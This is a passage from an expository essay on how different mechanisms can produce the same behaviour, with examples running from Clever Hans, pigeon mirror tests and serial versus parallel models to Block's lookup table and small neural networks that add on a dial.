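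Both findings may be right, because a person could combine the features of a face into a whole and still be poor at judging the distance between the eyes. "Processing faces normally" covers several abilities, and a person may be normal in some but not others.

D'Souza, Cole and colleagues (2015), in *Face processing in Williams syndrome is already atypical in infancy*, looked for differences much earlier in life. They let infants grow used to a simple drawn face, then changed either the features or only the spacing between them. An infant who notices a change tends to look longer. Typical infants noticed the change in spacing, but infants with Williams syndrome noticed only the change in features. Infants with Down syndrome showed a different pattern, so a general delay in development does not easily explain the result.

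This is strong evidence against the idea that a normal face module is present from the start in Williams syndrome. It is less informative about adults, who have had decades of practice with faces. Karmiloff-Smith (2002) had argued that even typical adults' specialised face processing may be a result of development rather than its starting point. If so, two people could reach the same score with different kinds of specialisation, neither of them present at birth.

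### Compensation in autism

In a standard false-belief test, a child sees Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the child has to say where she will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble has moved. Typical children usually pass at around four, while autistic children often fail at that age and later. Many autistic adults pass easily but still find everyday social life difficult.

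One explanation is that these adults acquired the ordinary ability late and that their difficulties have some other source. Another is that they compensate by deliberately working out what Sally believes, which other people keep track of without trying. An adult who reasons this way may pass the test but still miss a colleague's misunderstanding, because nobody in a conversation asks them to work out what the colleague believes.

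In 2009 Atsushi Senju and his colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with a task that involved no questions. They tested 19 adults with Asperger syndrome, which is now diagnosed as autism, and 17 other adults of similar age and IQ. All the autistic adults passed the ordinary false-belief tests. Both groups then watched films in which an actor saw a puppet hide a ball in one of two boxes. While the actor looked away, the puppet moved the ball to the other box and then took it out of the scene. Two windows lit up to signal that the actor was about to reach through one of them, and a camera recorded where the viewer looked.

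Someone who keeps track of the actor's belief should look at the window above the box where she last saw the ball. Senju's team scored the viewers' gaze so that 0 meant equal time on both windows. The comparison group averaged 0.42 in favour of the correct window, and the autistic group averaged almost exactly 0. The autistic viewers spent as long as the others looking at the windows, boxes and face combined, so a general lack of attention does not explain the difference. The first glance, a cruder measure, went to the correct window in 13 of the 17 comparison adults and 8 of the 19 autistic adults, a difference too small to rule out chance.

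The result has since proved hard to reproduce, even in people without autism. In *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?* (2018), Kulke, von Duhn and colleagues repeated four well-known gaze tasks with the original films, and only one reliably gave the original result. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (2018), Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues found the expected gaze pattern in 115 adults but not in 78 two-year-olds, and they had to exclude many participants. In another study, autistic and non-autistic adults differed at first, but not when they watched the scene again after seeing how it ended.

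A much larger collaboration supports part of the idea. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) found that the gaze of 703 adults distinguished an actor who knew where something was from one who did not, though the results for 521 toddlers were less clear. However, knowing that someone is ignorant is simpler than tracking a false belief, so this finding does not validate Senju's task. If a task does not reliably measure spontaneous tracking in most adults, a low score on it is poor evidence that an autistic adult lacks that process.

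Evidence for compensation also comes from measures other than gaze. Lucy Livingston and Francesca Happé define compensation as a process that improves a person's behaviour although the underlying difficulty remains. They and their colleagues compared autistic adolescents who did equally badly on a test of understanding other minds but differed in their social skills. Those with better social skills had higher IQs and better executive function (the ability to plan and control one's responses), and they reported more anxiety. This pattern would be expected if they were using general reasoning to do what other people do with less effort, though the study could not show that the effort caused the anxiety.

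Livingston and Happé also distinguish between shallow and deep compensation. A man who laughs whenever his colleagues laugh is using a shallow strategy, which will fail if someone asks him what was funny. A man using a deep strategy might work out why the remark amused each colleague from what that colleague knows. His answer may be as good as anyone's, but he is likely to need more time and to do worse when he is tired or when several people are talking at once. Varying the time available or adding a second task would therefore be a fairer test than another question about Sally.

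### Clever Hans

In Berlin in 1904, a horse called Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tell the time and spell out names. He answered questions by tapping a hoof, using a code for letters. His owner, a retired schoolteacher called Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him. Hans also answered when von Osten was absent, which seemed to rule out a trick, and a commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no sign of fraud.

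Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then tested whether Hans needed someone present who knew the answer. Hans correctly tapped the number on a card 98% of the time when the questioner had seen it, but only 8% of the time when the questioner had not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number to the horse and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right under this condition, compared with 29 of 31 when someone present knew the total.

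The horse evidently got the answer from people, and Pfungst tested how. He fitted Hans with large blinkers and found that Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst noticed that questioners bent forward slightly after asking a question, to look at the hoof, and that their heads jerked up a little when Hans reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Pfungst could make him start and stop by making these movements deliberately, whatever the question was.

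He later played the horse's part in a laboratory. Volunteers thought of a number while he tapped with his hand, and he stopped when he saw their heads move. All but two of 25 people gave him this cue without knowing it. This explains how honest questioners could have misled themselves and the commission.

Hans showed some intelligence in learning to read movements that a panel of educated observers had missed. But Pfungst's results showed that his taps did not depend on counting or adding. The many correct answers that people had collected before Pfungst were not evidence of either skill, and more of them would not have helped as long as the questioner knew the answers.

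### Pigeons and mirrors

In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup gave chimpanzees several days with a mirror, then anaesthetised them and painted red marks above an eyebrow and on an ear. When they woke, they touched the marks far more often once they could see themselves in the mirror, but monkeys did not. Gallup concluded that the chimpanzees recognised themselves, and that this required some concept of self.

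Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour by its history of reward, set out to produce the same performance without assuming any such concept. In 1981 they reported training three pigeons in two separate skills. The birds learned to peck at blue dots stuck to parts of their bodies that they could see, and to use a mirror to find places on the wall behind them where a blue dot had just appeared. The experimenters then put a dot on each bird's breast under a bib, so that the bird could see it only in the mirror. With the mirror uncovered, the pigeons pecked towards the dot much more often than without it.

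Roger Thompson and Cynthia Contie failed to replicate the experiment in the 1990s, but Emiko Uchino and Shigeru Watanabe succeeded in 2014 after training pigeons in a similar way. Pigeons can therefore learn the behaviour, although their success seems to depend on details of the training.

Gallup objected that nobody had taught the chimpanzees to touch marks. They also used the mirror on their own to pick food from their teeth and inspect parts of the body they could not otherwise see. The experimenters had rewarded the pigeons for each part of the performance and then combined the parts, so in his view it did not explain what the chimpanzees had done. He was right that two animals can pass the same test for different reasons. But this also means that touching a mark is not enough to demonstrate a concept of self, so his case rests largely on the chimpanzees' untrained behaviour around the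 test.

Epstein and his colleagues could reply that the chimpanzees had a history as well. A chimpanzee has touched its own face many thousands of times and had days to learn how its movements match those in the mirror. The pigeon results show that a history of this general kind can be enough to produce the behaviour, but not that it did so in the chimpanzees.

Later work with monkeys blurs the contrast between training and understanding. Liangtang Chang and colleagues reported in 2015 that they had trained rhesus monkeys to touch spots on their faces that they could both feel and see in a mirror. The monkeys then passed the mark test with spots they could not feel. Most of them also began, without any reward, to use mirrors to look at parts of their bodies they had never seen. If untrained exploration is the sign of self-recognition, as Gallup held, then training may have produced self-recognition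 in these monkeys. Otherwise, the exploration needs another explanation, perhaps in chimpanzees too.

### Morgan's canon

Many psychologists would choose the simpler explanation in such cases because of a rule that the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan set out in 1894. According to Morgan's canon, one should not attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. Morgan had in mind animals like his fox terrier, Tony, who could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn to do this. Tony used to push his head between the railings to look at the road, and one day he happened to lift the latch. He needed about three weeks of clumsy attempts before he went straight to the right place. A visitor who saw him open the gate after that might have thought that he understood latches.

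The canon helps to correct people's tendency to see human thoughts in animals. It can stop a psychologist from crediting a dog with reasoning that it lacks, but it can also lead them to deny reasoning that the dog has, an error the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial". It is also unclear what makes a process lower or simpler. An explanation of a chimpanzee's dealings with its rivals may need dozens of separate learned rules if it does not assume that the chimpanzee has any grasp of what those rivals can see.

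A little probability theory makes the objection more precise. Let H be the higher explanation, L the lower one and E the behaviour observed. Then

P(H | E) / P(L | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | L)] × [P(H) / P(L)].

The left side is how much more probable H is than L after we see the behaviour. The first ratio on the right is how much better H predicts the behaviour, and the second is how much more probable H was beforehand. If both explanations predict equally well that Tony will open the gate, the first ratio is 1 and seeing him open it doesn't change their relative probability. Anyone who then prefers L must have thought it more probable beforehand. That may be reasonable, but it needs separate support, such as evidence that dogs generally learn in this way.

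Suppose, by contrast, that Tony's slow progress over three weeks of practice has a probability of 0.8 if he learned by trial and error and 0.1 if he understood the latch. The observation then favours trial and error by eight to one, so someone who began with no preference should end up preferring that explanation. Morgan's observations therefore support his conclusion without the canon. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick has argued on similar grounds that psychologists should drop the canon and accept whichever explanation the evidence supports, or neither if the evidence doesn't favour one.

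Morgan later added that his canon does not rule out explaining a behaviour by a higher process if there is independent evidence that the animal has that process.

### Common descent and convergent evolution

Kinship between species can provide such evidence. Suppose that humans and chimpanzees both do something that their more distant relatives do not. If the same mechanism produces the behaviour in both, it need only have evolved once, in a shared ancestor, whereas two different mechanisms must have evolved separately. Other things being equal, one change is more likely than two. De Waal used this argument against Morgan's canon, since it favours the same explanation for chimpanzees as for humans even when that explanation involves higher mental processes.

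The argument from common descent is weaker if the behaviour is older than the mechanism. Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues suggested that the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees followed each other's gaze, deceived each other and made up after fights, all without thinking about other minds. In their view, humans later evolved the ability to think about minds and now apply it to behaviour they would have shown anyway. This account also requires only one evolutionary change, so common descent alone does not refute it. Experiments are needed to show whether chimpanzees respond to what a rival can see or only to where its head is pointing.

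Kinship is a more reliable guide to shared mechanisms when the mechanisms are known to be old in evolutionary terms. All mammals have an amygdala, and damage to it impairs learned fear in rats as it did in SP, which is a reason to expect that at least part of the process is the same. Researchers rely on such continuity when they study learned helplessness, in which a rat exposed to inescapable shocks later fails to escape shocks that it could avoid. Schulz and Scheuber point out that the rat is a model of depression only if some process in the rat also operates in depressed patients.

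The argument is much weaker for distant relatives. The last common ancestor of humans and birds lived more than 300 million years ago, and most of its descendants show no sign of recognising themselves in mirrors. If magpies do, as a group of German researchers reported in 2008, their lineage and ours probably acquired the ability independently. This would be convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits, and the mechanisms behind those traits can differ.

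Barn owls and gerbils can both locate a low sound by the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. If the path to one ear is 5 centimetres longer, the sound reaches that ear about 150 millionths of a second later, since sound travels at about 343 metres a second. In the owl's brain, signals from the two ears travel towards each other along nerve fibres that delay them by different amounts. Each cell along the fibres responds most when both signals reach it together, so the position of the most active cell indicates the direction of the sound.

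Mammals seem to use a different arrangement, although physiologists expected to find the same one. In gerbils, many of the cells respond most strongly to delays longer than the animal's small head can produce. The brain seems to work out direction from the balance of activity between its left and right sides, though some researchers still dispute the details. This difference is not surprising, because ears sensitive to airborne sound evolved separately in the ancestors of birds and mammals.

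Convergent evolution sometimes produces similar mechanisms as well as similar responses. Flies and mice both have cells that respond to movement in one direction and not the other, and they evolved much of this circuitry separately. Yet in both, the circuit compares the light at neighbouring points after delaying one of the signals, and it handles brightening and darkening in separate channels. Even unrelated animals may arrive at the same solution when a task has only a few workable ones, and there may be few good ways to detect motion with nerve cells.

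## Why behaviour can leave the mechanism undetermined

Pfungst could find out how Hans answered questions by testing him when nobody present knew the answer. A horse that could count would still answer correctly, but one that relied on watching people would not. For some pairs of mechanisms, nobody has found such a test yet, and for others none exists.

### Four related ideas

Equifinality is a claim about how things happen in the world. People often confuse it with multiple realisability, degeneracy and underdetermination.

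Multiple realisability is the thesis that the same kind of mental state or function can occur in different physical structures. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that an octopus could be in pain although its nervous system is very unlike ours. If so, pain can't be identical to one kind of human brain state. In 1974 Jerry Fodor made a similar argument about whole sciences. People can pay with coins, cheques or strings of shell beads, so a law of economics about payments will not correspond to any simple law of physics. Equifinality requires less, because only the outcome has to be the same. The girl who expects ridicule and the boy who can't hear the question are both silent, but not because they are in the same mental state.

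In a 2001 review, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally used the biological term "degeneracy" for the ability of structurally different parts to perform the same function. For example, six different three-letter sequences in the genetic code specify the amino acid leucine. Unlike redundant parts, which are copies of each other, degenerate parts may do different things when conditions change. Degeneracy is common in nervous systems. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. Over 400,000 of them produced a realistic rhythm, although the strengths of their connections varied widely.

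Evidence underdetermines a choice between theories when it fits more than one of them. This can happen without equifinality. The horse Clever Hans had only one way of answering arithmetic questions, but in 1904 the evidence fitted both the theory that he did arithmetic and the theory that he responded to people's unconscious cues. Equifinality can also occur without underdetermination, since an engineer who has built both an electronic calculator and a mechanical adding machine knows how each gets its answers. But known cases of equifinality are a good reason to suspect underdetermination elsewhere, because if two real mechanisms can produce a behaviour, observing it in a new animal does not show which one produced it.

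### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways a model can match a mind. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, calls two theories weakly equivalent when their different mechanisms give the same outputs for the same inputs. Strong equivalence also requires the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Pylyshyn calls these operations, and the rest of the fixed machinery that runs the algorithm, the functional architecture.

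Strong equivalence requires two systems to use the same basic operations. Suppose two machines both do long multiplication the way schools teach it. One has a built-in operation for multiplying two digits, so it gets 7 × 8 in a single step. The other has to add 7 eight times. They follow the same written procedure and get the same answers, but they are not strongly equivalent. The difference would show in their timing, because the second machine would slow down when the digits were larger. Strong equivalence doesn't require the same material, however, so a brass machine could be strongly equivalent to a silicon one.

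Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, consider this standard too demanding for comparing brains with computers, and weak equivalence too easy to meet. They propose an intermediate grade that requires two systems to match on seven features of how they work on a problem, including making and revising attempts, returning to the work over time, coping with uncertainty and deciding which problems are worth solving. Confusingly, they call this grade "strong" and rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard".

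The intermediate grade captures differences that a list of final answers leaves out, such as the difference between a mathematician who abandons four approaches before finding a proof and a student who copies the proof from a book. But Richardson and colleagues hold that observers can detect each feature in a system's behaviour, and they warn that a system may display a feature without carrying it out. Abandoned drafts are also output, and a system could produce them for show. A match on the seven features is therefore a match in more detailed behaviour, and it does not establish which algorithm produced the drafts.

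### How a serial process can mimic a parallel one

In 1966 the psychologist Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a short list of digits, then showed them a single digit and had them say as quickly as possible whether it was on the list. Response time increased linearly with the length of the list, by about 38 milliseconds for each extra digit. Sternberg concluded that people compare the digit they are shown with the remembered ones serially (one after another) rather than in parallel (all at the same time).

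Timing does not easily settle whether processing is serial or parallel, because both kinds of model can predict the same times. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, reviews two decades of proofs of this, many of them his own. A case with two remembered digits, A and B, shows how it can happen.

Suppose first that the two comparisons run in parallel and independently. Each takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 100 ms, so an unfinished comparison has about a 1% chance of finishing in the next millisecond, however long it has already been running. While both are running, the chance that one finishes in the next millisecond is about 2%, so the first finishes after 50 ms on average. The other still has about a 1% chance per millisecond, so it takes another 100 ms on average. The mean time to finish both is therefore 150 ms.

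Now suppose that the comparisons run serially, with A and B equally likely to go first. The time each comparison takes is exponentially distributed, with a mean of 50 ms for the first and 100 ms for the second. The mean total time is again 150 ms.

The match goes beyond the averages. Consider the probability density for A finishing at time s and B at a later time t. In the parallel model, it is the product of two independent exponential densities:

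(1/100)e^(−s/100) × (1/100)e^(−t/100) = (1/100)²e^(−(s + t)/100).

In the serial model, A goes first with probability ½, takes s, and leaves t − s for B:

½ × (1/50)e^(−s/50) × (1/100)e^(−(t − s)/100).

Since ½ × 1/50 = 1/100 and the exponents sum to −(s + t)/100, this is the same expression. The calculation for B finishing first is identical with the letters exchanged. Even an experimenter who could record the exact moment each comparison finished, over a million trials, could not tell from these data which model was true.

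The two models still describe different events. After 20 ms, a parallel system is usually working on both digits, while a serial one has usually not started on one of them. Townsend emphasises that a parallel system does not work like a serial one just because the two match mathematically for one kind of experiment.

Sternberg's straight line rules out some parallel models. If independent comparisons with a mean of 100 ms all run at full speed, the mean time to finish one, two, three and four of them is 100, 150, 183 and 208 ms. Each extra digit adds less than the one before, so the line bends. But the comparisons might share a fixed capacity. Suppose that one comparison alone takes 40 ms on average and that two at once each run at half speed. The first finishes after 40 ms on average, and the other then runs at full speed and takes another 40 ms on average. With n digits the mean total is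 40n ms, so the line is straight. A straight rising line therefore shows that capacity is limited, but not whether the limit comes from working serially.

Townsend complained that many psychologists knew about this problem but still called such results serial, usually because they thought the serial explanation was simpler. He warned that such a convention soon comes to be accepted as fact.

### How experiments can separate them

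The mimicry above holds for one set of conditions. A better experiment changes the two comparisons separately and measures how the effects combine. For example, the experimenter could show a person two symbols and blur one or both. Suppose a clear symbol takes 100 ms to process on average and a blurred one takes 200 ms. The table gives the mean times, assuming exponential times and independence for the parallel systems. The pattern also depends on whether the person must finish both symbols or can answer as soon as one is finished.

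| System | Both clear | One blurred | Both blurred | Effect of the second blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, must finish both | 200 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms | Same as the first |
| Serial, stops after one | 100 ms | 150 ms | 200 ms | Same as the first |
| Parallel, must finish both | 150 ms | 233 ms | 300 ms | Smaller than the first |
| Parallel, stops after one | 50 ms | 67 ms | 100 ms | Larger than the first |

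In a serial system, each blur adds its own delay, so the effects are additive. In a parallel system that has to finish both symbols, the person waits for the slower one. Some of the second delay passes while the other symbol is still being processed, so the effects are subadditive, meaning that the two blurs together add less time than the sum of their separate delays. If one symbol is enough, a single blur slows the response only a little because the clear symbol usually finishes first. With both symbols blurred, neither is fast, so the combined delay is more than the sum and the effects are superadditive. Townsend and Nozawa proved the superadditive result for independent parallel processes in 1988 and later extended the method from mean times to whole distributions.

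All this depends on selective influence, the assumption that blurring one symbol changes only the time spent on that symbol. The serial model that mimicked the parallel one can't satisfy it. To keep matching the parallel model when A is blurred and B is clear, its first stage has to take 67 ms on average instead of 50, even on trials when B goes first, so blurring A would have to slow the work on B. A researcher can therefore reject this serial model only if they accept selective influence. Doubting it is sometimes reasonable, since a blurred symbol may draw attention away from its neighbour. Placing the symbols further apart makes selective influence more plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

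The subadditive effect in the table is only 17 ms, so a researcher who runs too few trials can easily miss it and wrongly conclude that processing is serial. Each blur must also have a clear effect on its own. Townsend notes that some more complicated arrangements, neither purely serial nor purely parallel, can also produce subadditive effects.

He therefore recommended using several methods that rely on different assumptions. In one method, every item on the screen is a target, and the person can respond after finding any of them. A serial system that takes 100 ms to find the first target will take 100 ms however many targets there are. Independent parallel processes, each running at full speed, would take 100 ms with one target, 50 with two and 25 with four, because the person can respond as soon as the fastest process finishes. Parallel processes that share a fixed total capacity would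 be no faster with more targets, so a constant response time could come from either these or a serial system. Experiments of this kind have mostly found faster responses with more targets, which supports parallel processing in those tasks.

Another method compares accuracy when five items appear together for 200 ms with accuracy when they appear one at a time for 200 ms each. A serial system can spend only about 40 ms on each item when they appear together, so it should make more mistakes in that condition, while a parallel system with enough capacity should do equally well in both. Studies using this method around 1970 found support for parallel processing.

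Whether the mind works serially or in parallel depends on the task. In pattern-matching experiments, people seemed to process simple patterns in parallel and complex ones serially.

### The dispute over mental images

In 1973 Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. People took longer the further the letter was tilted from upright. A natural explanation is that they turned a mental picture of the letter until it was upright. Other psychologists, including Pylyshyn, thought that the mind stores what it sees as an abstract description, such as a list of lines with their lengths and angles. On this view, the feeling of having a picture in the head is real, but it does not reveal how the brain stores the information.

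Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that researchers could not determine the format of mental images from behaviour. A format yields no predictions until a theory specifies the processes that use it, so experiments test only the combination of format and processes. If the format changes, a suitable change in the processes can keep all the predictions the same.

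His proof relies on translation. Let I be a mental picture, T the process that turns it a little, and f a rule that translates each picture into a description. If different pictures always get different descriptions, a reverse rule f⁻¹ can recover the picture. A process for descriptions, T*, can then do the same work as T:

T*(f(I)) = f(T(f⁻¹(f(I)))) = f(T(I)).

The mimic recovers the picture, turns it and describes the result, so the two systems go through matching states and end with the same response. Translation takes time, so Anderson had to assume that the mimic could run fast enough. He thought this would rarely matter, because there is usually a shortcut that avoids translation. If a mental picture turns 10 degrees at each step, a letter tilted by 120 degrees takes 12 steps to turn upright. A system that uses descriptions could store the number 120 and subtract 10 at each step, which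 also takes 12 steps.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. One of the five fallacies he alleged was assuming that a reversible translation connects the states of rival theories. For example, if a description records that a letter has a curved stroke but not how curved, two slightly different pictures will get the same description. Nobody can recover the original picture from that description, and a person who relied on it could not tell the two curves apart. Anderson had stated that the translation must be reversible and argued that a complete description would meet this condition. His result therefore covers theories with complete descriptions, but not theories in which the mind stores only the main features.

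Pylyshyn also rejected the argument, although he opposed the idea of mental pictures. He imagined two theories that both predict how long people take to respond. In one, an equation gives the time, while in the other, the time depends on how many operations the system performs. He thought psychologists would rightly prefer the second because it explains why the response takes that long.

This is a good reason to reject a model that merely has the right times attached to it, but it does less to settle the case of the tilted letter. A system that uses a description could subtract 120 degrees at once instead of 10 at a time, and a computer that stores the letter as an array of dots could calculate the final position of every dot directly. A real sheet of paper has to pass through the angles in between because it is a physical object, but neither of these systems does, so both theories need a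 further reason for the small steps.

In an experiment by Stephen Kosslyn and his colleagues, people memorised a map of an island and imagined a speck moving from one place to another. They took longer when the places were further apart. Pylyshyn suggested that they might have been acting out their knowledge that longer journeys take more time. When he and a colleague instead asked people to judge the direction between places on the imagined map, distance made no difference to response times. So even when response times reflect real mental operations, those operations may depend on how a person understands the task rather than on the format of the memory.

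*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that when programs produce the same behaviour, only indirect evidence about the states between input and output can distinguish them. It reports that Pylyshyn regarded the relative complexity of the processing as the main evidence of this kind. To infer complexity from response times, however, a researcher has to assume which operations are basic and how long each takes. A wrong assumption will make the wrong algorithm seem to fit.

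Anderson thought that decisive evidence from the brain could settle the question, although none existed in 1978. He also considered simplicity and efficiency, but they favoured different answers. A single format for words and pictures would be simpler, while separate formats would let the mind process each kind of information faster. In 1999 Kosslyn and colleagues disrupted the early visual cortex with magnetic pulses, and people became slower at comparing imagined patterns of stripes. This is evidence that the area, which is laid out like a map of the visual field, contributes to imagery. It doesn't show that the map itself is the image, since the same area might also help to process a description.

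Theories of imagery remain testable despite Anderson's argument. If a model predicts the wrong times, it is wrong, and so is every model that makes the same predictions. But correct predictions do not show that people use the model's format.

### Block's lookup table

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as thinking if a judge who exchanged typed messages with it could not tell it from a person. Richardson and colleagues point out that this tests only weak equivalence. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine to show that even a perfect performance would not prove intelligence. His argument has four premises:

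1. In a typed conversation of limited length, there are only finitely many things that the judge and the machine could type.
2. Programmers with unlimited time could therefore list every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible.
3. A machine could store the list, find a conversation that begins like the present one and type the next reply in it. Whatever the judge typed, the machine would answer sensibly.
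4. A machine that only finds and copies stored replies is no more intelligent than a toaster. The intelligence in the replies is that of the programmers.

A system can therefore behave intelligently in every possible conversation of that length without being intelligent. Whether it is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its replies.

The obvious objection is that no such table could exist. If a conversation contains 200 words from the judge and the machine together, with just ten sensible choices for each word, the table would have to store 10²⁰⁰ conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the table would not fit even if each atom could store a whole conversation.

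Block replied that his target was a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were simply the capacity to converse sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be impossible in principle, not just too large to build. The size of the universe is irrelevant to this claim, although it does limit real machines. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has argued that if we assume a limit on a machine's storage, a long enough conversation can rule out a table of this kind.

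The same reasoning works for simple arithmetic. A child who has memorised every sum from 1 + 1 to 10 + 10 needs to remember only 100 answers, so getting 7 + 8 right doesn't show that she can add. A table for every pair of ten-digit numbers would need about 80 billion billion entries, far too many to memorise, so someone who reliably adds ten-digit numbers chosen at random must be calculating. This rules out a lookup table, but many other mechanisms remain possible because we still don't know how the person calculates.

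### Grain of description

Whether two systems behave identically depends on how finely someone describes their behaviour. In the earlier example, two children got 63 for 28 + 35, one by counting on and the other by adding columns. The child who counts will take longer if the second number is larger, and a slip will probably give her 62 or 64. The child who adds columns may forget to carry the one and answer 53. A teacher who records times and mistakes will probably notice the difference.

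Mechanisms also look more alike when described more coarsely. LibreTexts' *The Cognitive Vocabulary* gives the example of electromechanical and digital computers, which belong to different classes physically but to the same class at a more abstract level. Pylyshyn describes several levels of detail at which a set of rules can be compared with a mind. At the coarsest, the set as a whole only has to predict the right behaviour. At a finer level, each rule corresponds to something in the person's head, so a theory with 40 rules and one with 30 may make the same predictions but describe different minds. At the finest level he considers, even the symbols within each rule correspond to something real.

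In 1999 the philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected that a common argument for multiple realisability describes hunger coarsely but brains finely. The argument is that humans and octopuses both get hungry but have very different brains. Described finely, human and octopus hunger also differ, since the two animals want different foods and look for them in different ways. And brains differ much less when neuroscientists describe them coarsely enough to identify the same visual area in a monkey and a human. Neuroscientists rely on such descriptions to learn about human vision from monkeys.

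This weakens the argument from the octopus, but it doesn't refute multiple realisability in general. Barn owls and gerbils, for example, seem to locate sounds with circuits that differ in their arrangement, not just in microscopic detail. The two animals still differ when described in only enough detail to specify how each works out where a sound came from.

Any two systems count as the same if they are described coarsely enough, and as different if they are described in enough detail. Researchers should therefore choose a level of detail that suits their question before they compare systems. A teacher who wants to know which children can add may only need to see whether their answers are right, but to predict a child's next mistake, she needs to know the steps the child follows.

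### What no behavioural test could settle

More detailed behavioural data won't always reveal the mechanism. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it. For example, two boxes might each have one button and one lamp. In the first box, pressing the button changes nothing inside, and the lamp stays off. In the second, each press switches the box between two internal states, but the lamp is off in both states. The boxes have different mechanisms, yet no sequence of presses can distinguish them.

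A third box counts the presses and lights its lamp at the thousandth. After 999 presses it has behaved exactly like the other two, so an experimenter who stops there can't tell whether her box will light on the next press or never. Moore proved that if a box may have any number of internal states, no finite experiment can rule out every box that has behaved the same so far but would behave differently later.

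A limit on the number of states changes this. Suppose she knows the box has at most ten. Because she can only press the button, each state always leads to the same next state. Ten readings of the lamp, one before the first press and one after each of the first nine presses, must therefore cover every state the box will ever enter. If the lamp is off at every reading, it will never turn on. Shieber's argument about Block's table similarly relies on a limit to how much a machine can store.

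Two theories of the mind that predict the same responses at the same times under all possible conditions are like the first two boxes. Anderson's pictures and complete descriptions would be an example, provided that using the descriptions never took longer than using the pictures. Behaviour can't show which theory is right, and only evidence from inside the system could.

In most psychological disputes, some experiment could separate the rival theories. The serial and parallel models predicted different results if someone slowed the two comparisons separately. In the 1970s they may still have seemed as inseparable as the first two boxes, because they predicted the same results in the experiments that people were running. Pylyshyn was right that a claim can be true or false before anyone knows how to test it, as long as it is clear what would make it true. Until someone finds the test, though,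 there may be no good reason to believe one theory over the other. The dispute over whether warnings and shocks produce fear through one process or two is at this stage. The rival accounts make different predictions, for example about how people will respond to a masked face, but the experiments so far have not been decisive.

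## Neural networks that give the same answers by different computations

When two people give the same answers in the same time, a psychologist can seldom check directly whether they used the same method. Researchers can make this check in artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training starts from random strengths and gradually changes them until the outputs are right, but nobody specifies the steps the network will follow. Researchers can repeat the training from new random strengths to produce a second network for the same task. If the task is small, they can try every possible input to confirm that the two networks always give the same answer. They can then record any unit's activity, or change it and see how this affects the answer.

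### Adding on a dial

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, that networks that give the same answers may use different methods. They trained small networks to add numbers that wrap round, as hours do. On a 12-hour dial, for example, 5 + 9 gives 2. Their dial had 59 numbers, so there were 3,481 possible sums. The networks they studied most closely had learned to represent the numbers as points on circles, and the researchers described two ways of adding numbers represented like this.

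The "Clock" method adds angles. Each hour on a 12-hour dial is 30 degrees, so 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

The "Pizza" method takes the point halfway between the two positions, inside the dial, and works out the answer from its direction. The midpoint of 5 and 9 lies towards 7 o'clock, at 210 degrees, and twice 210 is again 420. The midpoint of 3 and 11, which also add up to 2, lies towards 1 o'clock, at 30 degrees. Twice 30 is 60, which is the same position on the dial as 420, so the answer is the same. Midpoints for the same sum always fall on one line through the centre, and the areas closest to each line look like slices of a pizza.

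If the two numbers are at angles α and β, and the dial has a radius of 1, their midpoint is

cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2)).

The part in the second pair of brackets gives the line, and the first factor gives the midpoint's distance from the centre. This distance is half the radius for 5 and 9, and zero for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is therefore the centre, which has no direction. 2 and 8 have the same midpoint, although their sum is different.

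A network can get round this by using several circles that space the numbers differently. Zhong and colleagues examined a network in which each circle had 59 steps. On one circle, each number was 3 steps on from the one before, so numbers 10 apart, such as 20 and 30, were 30 steps apart. That put them almost opposite each other, with their midpoint only 3% of the way from the centre to the rim. On another circle, each number was 17 steps on from the one before, so 20 and 30 were 170 steps apart. That is 7 steps short of three full turns, so they were close together and their midpoint was 93% of the way out. The network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers left it one circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with six.

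Zhong and colleagues compared this network with one that had normal attention, a component that adjusts how much each part of the input counts. Attention lets a network multiply signals together, which the Clock method requires. In the first network they had fixed the attention so that it could not do this. Both networks got every sum right, but three tests distinguished them:

- Each network gives every possible answer a score and chooses the highest. Under the Pizza method, the score of the right answer should depend on how far apart the two numbers are, while under the Clock method it should not. On a scale from 0 (distance explains the scores) to 1 (distance is irrelevant), the network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the other 0.85.
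- Taking a midpoint treats both numbers alike, so a small shift in the position of either should change the scores in the same way. The match between the two effects was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the other.
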